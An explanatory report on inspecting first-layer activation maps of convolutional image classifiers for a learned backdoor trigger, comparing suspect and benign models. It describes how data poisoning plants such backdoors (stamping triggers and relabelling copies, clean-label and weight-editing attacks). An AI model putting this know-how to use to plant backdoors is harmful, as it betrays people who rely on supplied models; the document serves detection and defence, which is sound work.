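# Inspecting first-layer activation maps for a learned backdoor trigger in convolutional networks

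## Backdoors, triggers and first-layer activation maps

Inspecting first-layer activation maps is a simple way to look for a backdoor in an image classifier that somebody else trained. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images correctly, but gives an output that an attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. The inspector runs the same image through the network with and without the trigger and compares the first layer's outputs. If the inspector also has a benign model, one trained without the backdoor, they run the same pair of images through it to see how much of the response occurs even without a backdoor.

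Networks need to be checked for backdoors because many users do not train their own. They download a trained network from a model-sharing site, or send a description of one to an outside firm and get back the weights, the numbers set by training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in those weights, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits them with the first such attack. The suspect model is a network from one of these sources that may or may not have a backdoor.

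### Planting a backdoor by data poisoning

An attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which changes the training examples but not the network's design. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on each copy, labeled the copies to suit the attack, and added them to the originals. They then trained the network mostly as usual, though in some runs they had to adjust settings such as the step size before the training error would settle. With 60,000 training images and a share of one in ten, the attacker adds 6,000 stamped copies.

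Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the stamping as a formula:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $\hat{x}$ is the triggered input, $p$ is the trigger pattern, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, which blend the pattern into the image.

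Suppose that every stamped copy is labelled 1. The copies include 3s, 7s and 8s, and only the trigger distinguishes them from the correctly labelled originals. Recognizing the digit correctly does nothing to lower the error on those copies, so training pushes the weights towards a solution in which the trigger, when present, outweighs the digit. Meanwhile, the unstamped originals keep pushing the weights towards recognizing digits correctly. Gu and colleagues picture the outcome as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a last stage that chooses between their answers. The attacker cannot actually add a second network, since the customer specified the design and would notice, so one ordinary-looking set of weights has to do both jobs.

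Relabelled poisoned images are easy to spot when someone checks the training set by hand. Some attackers therefore keep the original labels and alter the images so that the network still ties the trigger to one class. NIST notes that these "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned samples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also describes attacks that involve no training data, in which the attacker edits the weights of a finished network or flips single bits of it in memory. Even if the supplier of a finished network handed over a clean training set, the network could therefore still contain a backdoor.

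### Why accuracy on clean images does not reveal it

Gu and colleagues assume that a customer tests a delivered network on labelled images held back from training and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. A backdoored network passes this test because the held-back images don't contain the trigger. In their digit experiments, they put the trigger in a corner that is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. The backdoored networks classified clean digits about as accurately as a network without a backdoor.

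Two separate numbers are therefore needed. Abbasi and colleagues define them for a classifier $f$, a test image $x$ with true label $y$, and an operation $T$ that adds the trigger:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\,[\,f(x) = y\,] \qquad\qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr\,[\,f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\,]$$

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants both to be high. The two can vary independently, so a network with 99% clean accuracy can have an attack success rate near 0% or near 100%.

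As written, the second formula averages over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. On a test set with ten equally common digits, a perfect benign model that is unaffected by the trigger would therefore score 10%, because it labels the target digit correctly. Excluding the target class from the count removes the problem. Gu and colleagues report the same quantity as an error rate on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error in their results means the attack succeeds. Measuring against the attacker's labels also covers attacks in which the chosen output depends on the digit, such as one that turns every 3 into a 4 and every 4 into a 5.

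Measuring attack success rate requires the trigger or a good guess at it. Someone who has neither can still measure clean accuracy but will learn nothing about the backdoor from it, which is why one would look inside the network.

### One small digit classifier

The details are easiest to follow in a small network, such as the one Gu and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits, which reaches 99.5% accuracy when trained without a backdoor. It takes a 28×28-pixel greyscale image as input. Its first layer has 16 filters, each a 5×5 array of learned weights, and produces one 24×24 grid of values per filter.

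Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe what each filter does. It starts in the top left corner of the image, over a patch of 25 pixels. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the 25 products, and that sum belongs to the first position of the output grid. The filter then moves one pixel to the right and the calculation repeats, row after row, with the same 25 weights at every stop. (Strictly, mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation and reserve "convolution" for a version that flips the filter first. For learned filters the distinction makes no difference.)

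A filter $k$ pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time across an image $i$ pixels wide, has $(i - k) + 1$ possible positions, so the output here is $(28 - 5) + 1 = 24$ pixels wide. Many networks add a border of zeros, called padding, to stop the output from shrinking. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents LeNet-5, a close relative of this network, with two pixels of padding in its first layer, which keeps the output at 28×28.

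Two more steps turn the sum into an activation. The network adds a bias, one learned number per filter, and then applies a non-linear function. In this network that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. For filter $j$, with weights $W_j$ and bias $b_j$, the value at row $r$ and column $c$ of the output is

$$A_j(r,c) = \max\!\left(0,\; b_j + \sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} W_j(u,v)\; X(r+u,\; c+v)\right)$$

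where $X$ is the image and $r$ and $c$ run from 0 to 23. The whole 24×24 grid $A_j$ is the activation map of filter $j$ for that image. The literature also calls it a feature map.

A hypothetical 5 × 5 filter has weights of 0.3 in its middle column and −0.1 everywhere else, with a bias of −0.2. Pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Over a black patch, the weighted sum is 0, the bias lowers the total to −0.2, and ReLU turns that into 0. Over a white vertical stroke one pixel wide that lines up with the middle column, the sum is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.3. If the stroke is one column to the side, the total is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, and ReLU again gives 0. The filter therefore responds to thin upright strokes, and its map for a handwritten 1 would show a bright line on black. Because ReLU turns both −0.2 and −0.7 into 0, a change in the image that moves the total from one to the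 other would be visible in the values before ReLU but not in the map after it.

The values in an activation map depend on where in the calculation they are read. In this report, an activation map holds the values after the non-linear function unless the text says otherwise. The thesis *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains that residual networks, a common deeper design, usually have a step called batch normalisation between the convolution and the non-linear function. This step shifts and rescales each filter's output, so reading the layer before or after it gives different maps of the same image.

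The 16 maps form a stack, and each filter's position in the stack is called a channel. The first layer has 416 learned numbers (16 × 25 weights and 16 biases) and turns 784 pixels into 9,216 activations. The network then averages each map over 2×2 blocks, reducing it to 12×12, applies a second convolutional layer of 32 filters, and averages again. Two fully connected layers, of 512 and 10 units, then produce one probability per digit. Each second-layer filter has a separate 5×5 array of weights for each of the 16 channels and sums the results. From the second layer on, a single map can therefore combine evidence from all the first-layer filters, whereas a first-layer map depends only on one filter and the raw pixels.

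### Weights, activation maps and heatmaps

Three kinds of picture circulate in discussions of what a network has learned, and people mix them up.

A picture of a filter shows its weights. For the digit network, it is a tile of 25 grey squares, dark for negative weights and light for positive ones, and it is the same for every input image. First-layer filters are the easiest to read because they act directly on pixels. *Dive into Deep Learning* reproduces those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and notes that they resemble filters engineers used to design by hand. The best-known published picture of a backdoor in a first layer, from Gu and colleagues, also shows filter weights, although readers sometimes remember it as showing activation maps.

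An activation map shows one filter's response to one image, so it changes when the image does. *In situ TensorView* (2018), which presents a tool for watching networks during training, displays weights and activation maps separately. Its example is another small digit-style network with 16 first-layer filters. The maps suggested that several of those filters were redundant, and the tool grouped them by the correlation between their activations. The paper concedes that a viewer looking at the same maps might not quite agree with the grouping, which is a small reason for caution about judging maps by eye.

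A heatmap of important regions, by contrast, starts from the network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and weights each by how strongly a chosen class's score depends on it, measured as the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a single coarse heatmap, 14×14 in the networks used in the paper, that estimates which regions of the image raised the score for that class.

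A bright spot in a first-layer activation map means that a patch of the image matched a filter. The map contains no class score, and later layers may multiply that activation by weights close to zero, so a bright spot over the trigger does not prove that the trigger decided the output. Even a heatmap, which is meant to show how much each region influenced the output, only estimates that influence.

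### What the inspector has to work with

What came with the network determines which of these pictures an inspector can make. The full comparison requires the weights, some clean images, the trigger and a benign model, which is more than most people have.

| What the inspector has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Comparing outputs with and without a suspected trigger; no filter pictures and no maps |
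| Weights only | Filter pictures, statistics of the weights, responses to random noise |
| Weights and clean images | Activation maps for ordinary inputs; clean accuracy, if the images have labels |
| The same, plus a known or suspected trigger | Difference maps; attack success rate for each possible target class |
| The same, plus a benign model | The same difference maps in a network without the backdoor |

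A difference map is the activation map for the triggered input minus the map for the clean input, from the same filter.

Published detection methods mostly assume that the inspector has limited information. Yu and colleagues consider a model-sharing platform that must screen thousands of uploads without any images. Their scanner reads only the weights of the last layer and uses no activation maps. On their own benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, it caught 97% of them, with false alarms on about 1% of clean ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), written for a type of model that links images with text, assumes the inspector has the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's task, but no trigger. The inspector must search for one by optimisation, a procedure called trigger inversion. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution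 Shift* (2026), the inspector does not need the weights. It uses the model's raw predictions, a small set of benign images and figures on how often each kind of object occurred in training. The paper argues that access to the images and frequency figures is realistic because the American TrojAI programme supplies both with the models it gives out for testing.

Clean images are fairly easy to get, but the trigger is harder to find. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger exactly, so their experiments give the clearest comparisons of activation maps with and without it. Outside the laboratory, an inspector might have a suspected trigger, such as an odd sticker in a photograph that the network got wrong, or a mark that appears in the same corner of several training images. The inspector can still make the comparison with a suspected trigger, but if the maps show no difference,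 the guess may just have been wrong.

The natural way to get a benign model is to train the same design on trusted data. This is easy for the digit network, but for a large network, the customer went to an outside supplier to avoid the expense of training. A customer who has trained a benign model also no longer needs the suspect one.

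## What a first-layer filter does when it meets a trigger

Adding a trigger changes some of an image's pixels, which changes the first layer's output in almost any network, including a benign one. An inspector needs to know how large this ordinary response is before treating a bright spot on a suspect model's map as evidence of a backdoor. For the first layer, the inspector can calculate it by hand.

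### The change before ReLU

Write $Z_j$ for what filter $j$ produces before ReLU, which is the weighted sum plus the bias. Let $X$ be the clean image and $\Delta$ the change that the trigger makes to each pixel, so that the triggered image is $X + \Delta$. Subtracting one output from the other gives

$$Z_j(X+\Delta)(r,c) - Z_j(X)(r,c) = \sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} W_j(u,v)\,\Delta(r+u,\,c+v)$$

The bias and the clean image contribute equally to both outputs, so subtracting one output from the other leaves only the filter applied to the pixel change. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) also starts from the fact that the first layer's output before the non-linear function is linear in its input.

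The formula contains only the filter's weights and the pixel change, so a filter can respond to the trigger whether or not the network has a backdoor. If a single pixel changes, each affected position on the map changes by one weight times the change in brightness. The filter responds unless every weight that reaches the pixel is zero. Weights of exactly zero are unusual in a trained filter, but very small weights are not. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public models and found that, on average, 12% of the filters in a layer had all their weights close to zero. Such a filter barely responds to any input, including the trigger.

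With larger triggers, the products can cancel. If a filter's weights add up to zero, a large white square on a black background changes its output only along the square's edges. For colour images, a filter has separate weights for red, green and blue and adds the three results. If it subtracts green from red and has zero weights for blue, a grey square on black produces zero, because grey raises red and green equally. Some filters in a benign model may therefore not respond to a particular trigger, depending on its shape and colour.

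The change also depends on what the trigger covers. In the stamping formula, $\Delta = m \odot (p - X)$, so stamping a white square on a white stroke changes no pixels and therefore no filter outputs. Gu and colleagues placed the trigger in a corner that is always dark, so the pixel change and the resulting difference in filter output before ReLU are the same for every image.

### How much of the change passes ReLU

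How much of the change remains after ReLU depends on the value the clean image produced at that position. The numbers below are invented.

| Clean value before ReLU | Change from the trigger | Clean and triggered values after ReLU | Difference map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 and 0.8 | +0.3 |
| −0.05 | +0.3 | 0 and 0.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 and 0 | −0.1 |

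ReLU can pass all, part or none of the change a trigger makes to a filter's output, but it never enlarges that change. The same trigger can therefore show in one image's activation map and not in another's, even when the change before ReLU was identical.

On a black background, the clean value is just the bias. If the bias is negative, a single white pixel shows up in the map after ReLU only where the weight over it exceeds the magnitude of the bias, and negative weights leave no trace. An inspector who wants to know whether a filter reacted at all should therefore read the values before ReLU, because the map after ReLU shows only how much of the reaction the later layers received.

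### One white pixel in the digit network

Suppose a black 28×28 image has one white pixel, at row 25 and column 25, counting from 0. A 5×5 filter first reaches that pixel when it starts at row 21, where it covers rows 21 to 25. The last possible starting row is 23, because this network has no padding. The same holds for the columns, so the pixel affects 3 × 3 = 9 of the map's 576 positions. A pixel in the middle of the image would affect 25.

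When the filter starts at row 21, column 21, the pixel lies under the weight in the filter's bottom right corner. When the filter starts at row 23, column 23, the pixel lies under the centre weight. The nine changes are therefore the nine weights in the lower right part of the filter, rotated by 180 degrees, and the other 16 weights never cover the pixel.

The following two filters have invented weights. The first is the upright-stroke filter from the previous section, with 0.3 in its middle column and −0.1 everywhere else, but now with a bias of −0.05. Its middle column covers the pixel only at three positions, all in the map's last column, and the output there is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. At the other six positions the result is −0.1 − 0.05 = −0.15, which ReLU turns into 0, so the map shows a short upright bar in the corner.

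The second is a trigger-dedicated filter, which responds strongly to the trigger and little to ordinary image content. It has a weight of 1.2 in the centre, −0.3 everywhere else and a bias of −0.1. Where its centre lies over the pixel, it gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The other eight positions give −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, which becomes 0.

| Response after ReLU (invented weights) | Ordinary filter | Trigger-dedicated filter |
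|---|---|---|
| Peak response to the white pixel | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Positions that respond to it | 3 | 1 |
| Response to a thin upright stroke under the middle column | 1.45 | 0 |

On the stroke, the second filter computes 1.2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0 before the bias, and its output after ReLU is 0. The negative weights around the centre make the filter respond to isolated bright spots but very little to handwriting.

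Both filters produce a bright mark in the same corner. If the display software rescales each map separately to fill the full brightness range, the two marks can look equally strong, a problem discussed in the next section.

An untrained network can also respond to the trigger. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) gives the default starting weights in PyTorch, a widely used software library. For a 5×5 filter on a greyscale image, these are random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. If the bias is zero, the largest of the nine weights applied to the pixel averages 0.16, and the chance that all nine are negative is 1 in 512. Nearly every untrained filter would therefore show a mark in the corner.

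In a benign model, the ordinary filter's response passes to the later layers. The network averages it over 2×2 blocks, which reduces it to at most 0.125, and the second layer then applies the same weights it applies to parts of strokes elsewhere in the image. Ordinary training has not associated a mark in that corner with any digit, so a visible first-layer response can easily leave the prediction unchanged.

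### What one filter cannot express

Each value in the map depends on only a 5×5 block of pixels, so if the trigger is an 8×8 square, no first-layer filter in the digit network can cover all of it. One filter may respond to its edges and another to its corners, but an ordinary object with the same edge or corner would produce the same values. Many networks use 3×3 first-layer filters, which cover even less. In the digit network, a second-layer filter covers a 5×5 block of averaged values, which together depend on 14×14 pixels, so the second layer is the first where a single filter could respond to the whole square.

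A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so the trigger-dedicated filter above gives 1.1 for a lone white pixel in the middle of the image, just as it does in the corner. If a backdoor is to work only when the pixel is in the bottom right corner, a later layer has to add that condition. The digit network can do this in its first fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position in the maps it receives.

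Near the image border, a filter's response to a patch can depend on where the patch is. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that a network with one convolutional layer, followed by a step that keeps only the largest value, can classify a patch's location perfectly. Such a network can learn filters whose response to the patch falls inside the image for some locations and outside it for others. In the digit example, a filter whose only positive weight is in its top left corner responds to a white pixel in the middle of a black image but not to one at row 25, column 25, because the filter cannot place that weight over it.

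Without padding, no first-layer filter can respond to a lone white pixel in the corner of a black image but ignore the same pixel in the middle, because every weight that can be applied to a corner pixel can also be applied to one in the middle.

Moving the trigger can make the attack fail. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks in which all the poisoned training images carry the same trigger in the same place, and showed that these attacks are vulnerable when the trigger at test time does not match in appearance or position. Away from the borders, a moved trigger produces the same first-layer response in a new place if the background is the same, so the spot on the map can keep its full size even when the attack fails.

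### Why separately trained first layers resemble one another

The invented upright-stroke filter is typical of what networks learn. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues observe that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn two kinds of first-layer filter. One is the Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that responds to edges at a particular angle, and the other is a blob of colour. These appear so reliably that researchers who find anything else suspect badly chosen training settings or a software bug.

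Yosinski et al. (2014) tested how general the filters are using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They split the classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, the new network was almost as accurate as one trained on those classes from the start, so the first layer had learned very little that was specific to its own 500 classes. Accuracy dropped more clearly when they copied four or more layers.

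The resemblance extends to other kinds of training. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026), networks learned without class labels by matching altered copies of the same image. Their first-layer filters became regular stripes on all the datasets tested, although some ways of altering the images gave more localised filters. An edge detector responds to the edge of a high-contrast sticker whether or not an attacker has trained the network to treat the sticker as a trigger, so a benign model with ordinary filters can respond to many triggers.

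Chowers and Weiss measured the resemblance and looked for its cause. They broke image patches down into basic patterns $u_i$, from broad shading to fine detail, and calculated how strongly a set of $K$ filters, $w_1$ to $w_K$, responds to each pattern:

$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1 \cdot u_i)^2 + \dots + (w_K \cdot u_i)^2}{K}}$$

The list of values $e_i$ is the layer's energy profile. The profiles correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between networks of the same design that started from different random weights, and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two different designs. Networks trained on random class labels still had profiles that correlated at 0.90 or more with those from the true labels. The first layer's general character thus seems to come mainly from the image statistics and the training method, and much less from what the network is learning to recognise.

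The explanation assumes that no pattern within a patch predicts the label. One of their experiments deliberately broke this assumption by sorting the images by how strongly one pattern appeared in them and using the sorted groups as classes. The correlation between the true-label and random-label profiles then fell to around zero. A trigger also links a pattern to a label, since the poisoned images share both the trigger and a chosen label, and this could lead training to develop an unusual filter. The link is much weaker, though, because a small trigger affects few patches and only the poisoned share of the images.

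A normal energy profile also doesn't rule out an unusual filter. The profile averages over all the filters, so one odd filter among 64 hardly shows unless its weights are very large. More generally, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 overview, reports that how similar two networks' internal representations appear depends heavily on the measure used to compare them.

Comparing filters one by one shows more variation. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starts. Their accuracy ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers matched each of the 96 first-layer filters in one network to the filter in another whose activations were most similar over the whole validation set. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst only about 0.3. Even benign models have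 first-layer filters without a close counterpart in other models, so an unmatched filter is not suspicious by itself.

Design and training method add to the variation. In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, filters were broadly similar across tasks and kinds of image, but classification models differed most in their first and last layers. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. A network that learned only from those outputs had smoother first-layer filters, with a correlation of 0.747 between their colour channels. The correlation was 0.544 for a network that also learned from ordinary labels, close to that of the normally trained network. A benign reference should therefore share the suspect model's design and, as far as possible, its data and training method.

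### How much the first layer needs to learn

A network may not need learned filters in its first layer. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of several networks at its random starting weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. The deeper networks performed about as well as they did with a trained first layer, apparently because later layers compensated.

Results elsewhere are less favourable to random filters. Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet dropped quickly when they made the first one or two layers random, though they warned that other settings might have done much better. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the best network with one random convolutional layer reached 66.5% on CIFAR-10, against 68.1% with a learned one. The gap widened when all three layers of a network were random, to 74.8% against 89.3%.

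Experiments from 2023 help explain the disagreement. Gavrikov and Keuper froze every filter larger than a single pixel at its random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, designs with trainable 1×1 filters after the frozen ones lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16. A 1×1 filter forms a weighted sum of the maps it receives. Because convolution is linear, this sum equals the map of a single filter whose weights are the same weighted sum of the frozen filters' weights, provided that no non-linear step comes between the two layers. With enough random filters, a 1×1 filter can therefore reproduce the output of almost any filter.

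None of these experiments included a backdoor, but the same reasoning applies to backdoored networks. If several unremarkable filters each respond a little to the trigger, a later layer can combine their responses into a trigger detector. A network can learn a backdoor by dedicating a first-layer filter to the trigger, but it probably doesn't need to.

### Size and selectivity

A learned response to the trigger has to be larger than an ordinary one, and the same filter has to respond little to other things. A large activation is informative only relative to what the same filter normally produces. Multiplying all of a first-layer filter's weights and its bias by 10 makes its activations ten times larger, but the digit network's predictions stay exactly the same if the second-layer weights applied to that channel are divided by 10. In the example, the ordinary filter responds about a sixth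 as strongly to the trigger as to an upright stroke. The trigger-dedicated filter responds to the trigger and not to the stroke at all, however its weights are scaled.

The size of the difference between two filters also depends on how the activation changes are summarised. Trigger activation change is the average absolute change in a channel's activation when the trigger is added to a set of inputs. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) instead squares the changes within each map, adds them up, takes the square root, and then averages over the images. For the two invented filters, the peaks differ by a factor of 4.4. The factor falls to 2.5 with the square-root version and to 1.5 with a plain average of absolute changes, because the ordinary filter responds at three positions and the dedicated one at a single position. All of these measures require the trigger,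 so the paper uses its version to study backdoors and rules it out as a defence.

A benign model of the same design shows what range of responses to expect. If, relative to its response to clean digits, one filter in the suspect model responds far more strongly to the trigger than any filter in the benign model does, training has probably tuned that filter to something like the trigger. Because each network has only 16 filters and benign networks vary somewhat, several benign models trained from different random starts show that range much better than one does.

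## Comparing a benign and a suspect model on the same input

The comparison takes four runs. The benign model and the suspect model each process the clean input $x$ and the triggered input $\hat{x}$, and the inspector subtracts within each model before comparing across them:

$$D^{\text{suspect}}_j = A^{\text{suspect}}_j(\hat{x}) - A^{\text{suspect}}_j(x) \qquad\qquad D^{\text{benign}}_k = A^{\text{benign}}_k(\hat{x}) - A^{\text{benign}}_k(x)$$

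Separately trained networks have different filters, so their maps of the same triggered input differ all over the image. Subtracting each model's clean map from its triggered map before comparing the models removes those differences wherever the trigger changed nothing.

### The procedure in order

1. Put both networks in inference mode and turn off random cropping and other training-time alterations. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in the batch, so the clean and triggered maps could differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the trigger. Cropping can cut off a small trigger altogether, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, suspect happened in some of their own training runs.

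2. Stamp the trigger on the image before any preprocessing, then subtract the two preprocessed images to see which pixels changed. Resizing can smear one white pixel over several grey ones. Some software also rescales each image by its own average brightness, in which case one pixel in the corner slightly changes the whole image.

3. Make the four runs and save the first layer's values before and after ReLU, since ReLU can hide a reaction. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* gives another reason to keep the earlier values: in the neurons that carry a backdoor, their distribution differs markedly between benign and poisoned data. In PyTorch, the ReLU step often overwrites its input to save memory, so the inspector has to copy the values first or the two records will be identical.

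4. Form the difference maps and check them outside the trigger's reach. With $k \times k$ filters that move one pixel at a time, a trigger $h$ pixels high and $w$ wide affects at most $(h+k-1)(w+k-1)$ positions, and fewer near a border. Everywhere else, the first-layer difference should be zero apart from rounding. If it isn't, the set-up has an error, most likely in one of the first two steps.

5. Repeat over many images and keep the result for each one. A median with the 5th and 95th percentiles shows whether the trigger produces a similar response on most images or a large one on a few.

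6. Match the suspect model's channels to the benign model's, compare the difference maps on a shared scale, and repeat the runs with control patches.

The four runs also produce predictions, so the inspector can calculate the attack success rate for both models from the same images. If a suspected trigger changes no predictions in the suspect model, it may be the wrong pattern, and its difference maps provide little evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

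More images do not always add information. In the digit example, the corner is always black, so the inspector learns no more from a thousand images than from one. In photographs, the background varies, and so does the share of the change that passes ReLU. Even then, running ten thousand images through one benign network gives information only about that network.

### Choosing the benign model

The benign model should match the suspect one in design, including filter size, padding and stride, and, as far as possible, in training data. If the suspect model has 5×5 filters and the benign one has 3×3 filters, a single pixel in the middle of the image affects 25 positions in each of the suspect model's activation maps and 9 in each of the benign model's.

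Preprocessing matters just as much. Suppose one network receives pixel values from 0 to 1, while the other receives the same values after subtracting the mean and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.3. A white pixel on a black background then changes the input by 1 in the first network and by 3.3 in the second, so identical filters would give responses that differ by a factor of 3.3.

An inspector can lower the chance of a false alarm by using more benign models, each trained from a different random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images). The inspector can reduce each network to one score, such as the largest response of any of its filters to the trigger, divided by that filter's usual response to clean images. If the suspect model differs from four benign ones only in its seed, it has a one in five chance of getting the highest score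 even without a backdoor. With 19 benign models, the chance falls to one in 20. Few inspectors could train 19 copies of a large network, and the calculation doesn't hold if the supplier also used different data or settings.

Ideally, the benign model starts from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the suspect one. Many suppliers adapt a public network to a new task instead of training from scratch. If the inspector adapts the same network on trusted data, channel 7, for example, starts as the same filter in both models, and the two channels usually still correspond after training. The inspector can then compare the difference maps channel by channel without first working out which channels match.

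Starting both models from the same public checkpoint has drawbacks. If the checkpoint already contains the backdoor, the reference may not be benign. If both parties froze the first layer, their first-layer maps are identical and comparing them reveals nothing. Such models also tend to resemble each other more than independently trained ones do, so they understate normal variation. Measuring that variation still requires networks trained from separate seeds.

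### Finding the same channel in both networks

When two networks were trained separately, channel 7 in one has no particular connection to channel 7 in the other. Someone could swap two first-layer filters along with their biases, then swap the second-layer weights that read those channels, and the network would give the same output for every image. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this for fully connected layers as

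$$W_1' = P\,W_1, \qquad b_1' = P\,b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2\,P^{\top}$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that puts the rows in a new order. The channels of convolutional networks have a similar symmetry, as *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes. The digit network's 16 filters can stand in 16!, or about 21 trillion, equivalent orders, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

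One way to find counterparts is to compare the filters' weights. The inspector writes each filter as a list of 25 numbers and computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two filters have the same pattern at any positive scale:

$$\text{similarity}(W_j, V_k) = \frac{W_j \cdot V_k}{\lVert W_j\rVert\,\lVert V_k\rVert}$$

Ainsworth and colleagues use the product in the numerator without dividing by the lengths. The division is useful for an inspection because it prevents a filter from being chosen as a match just because its weights are large. Matching by weights needs no images and is simple in the first layer, where both networks receive the pixels in the same order. Deeper layers are harder to match because the meaning of their weights depends on the order of the previous layer's channels. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best match across all layers at once is NP-hard in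 networks with more than two layers, so no fast exact method is known. Their approximation takes between seconds and a few minutes.

The other way is to compare responses. Li and colleagues did this by calculating the correlation between every pair of channels, treating each position in each image as one observation:

$$c_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(A_j - \mu_j)(B_k - \nu_k)\big]}{\sigma_j\,\tau_k}$$

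Here $A_j$ and $B_k$ are the activations of the two channels at the same position, $\mu_j$ and $\nu_k$ are their averages, and $\sigma_j$ and $\tau_k$ are their standard deviations. Doubling all of a filter's activations doesn't change the correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Correlation could miss nonlinear relationships, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect them. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

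They also tried two rules for turning correlations into pairs. The looser rule pairs each channel with its most correlated counterpart, even if that counterpart is already paired with another channel. The stricter rule pairs each channel with a different counterpart and maximises the total correlation. Where the two rules produced different pairs, the stricter rule's were often much worse.

The looser rule is safer for an inspection because a trigger-dedicated filter may have no counterpart in a benign model, and the strict rule would pair it with whichever channel was left over. In the one-pixel example, the invented upright-stroke and trigger-dedicated filters have a cosine similarity of 0.39, although they respond to quite different things. If they were paired, subtracting their difference maps would produce a striking image, mostly because the filters were badly matched.

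The inspector should record the correlation beside each pair and leave channels without a good partner unpaired. Even between benign networks, Li and colleagues found no partner with a correlation above 0.5 for 17% of first-layer channels, or about 16 of 96. The information in such a channel may still exist in the other network, spread over several filters. When Li and colleagues predicted each first-layer channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels, they needed 4.7 channels on average.

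The matching should use only clean images, because on triggered ones the response under investigation could influence the pairing. If a filter dedicated to the trigger gives zero on every clean image, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. Matching on the values before ReLU avoids this in most cases. The inspector should still record that the filter gives zero on every clean image after ReLU, since few ordinary filters would.

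### Two ways to misread the difference maps

In the one-pixel example, the ordinary filter's difference map peaks at 0.25 and the trigger-dedicated filter's peaks at 1.1. Plotting software often scales each map separately so that its largest value appears white. Both maps then show an equally white mark in the corner, and the viewer cannot see that one response is more than four times the other. On a shared scale from 0 to 1.1, the ordinary filter's mark is 23% as bright as the other.

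All the maps in a comparison should share one scale, with its limits printed beside them. Difference maps can contain negative values, so their scale should extend equally far above and below zero, with one colour for increases, another for decreases and a neutral shade for zero. If some filters respond much more strongly than others, a second set of maps can show each response relative to that filter's clean activations.

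The other mistake is to average over the whole map. The white pixel can affect only 9 of the 576 positions. Even if the trigger-dedicated filter gave 1.1 at all nine, the average would be 9 × 1.1 / 576 = 0.017. It gives 1.1 at only one position, so the average is 0.0019.

| Summary of the difference map after ReLU | Ordinary filter | Trigger-dedicated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Brightness of the peak, each map on its own scale | 100% | 100% |
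| Brightness of the peak, shared scale | 23% | 100% |
| Average over the 9 positions the trigger can reach | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Average over all 576 positions | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |

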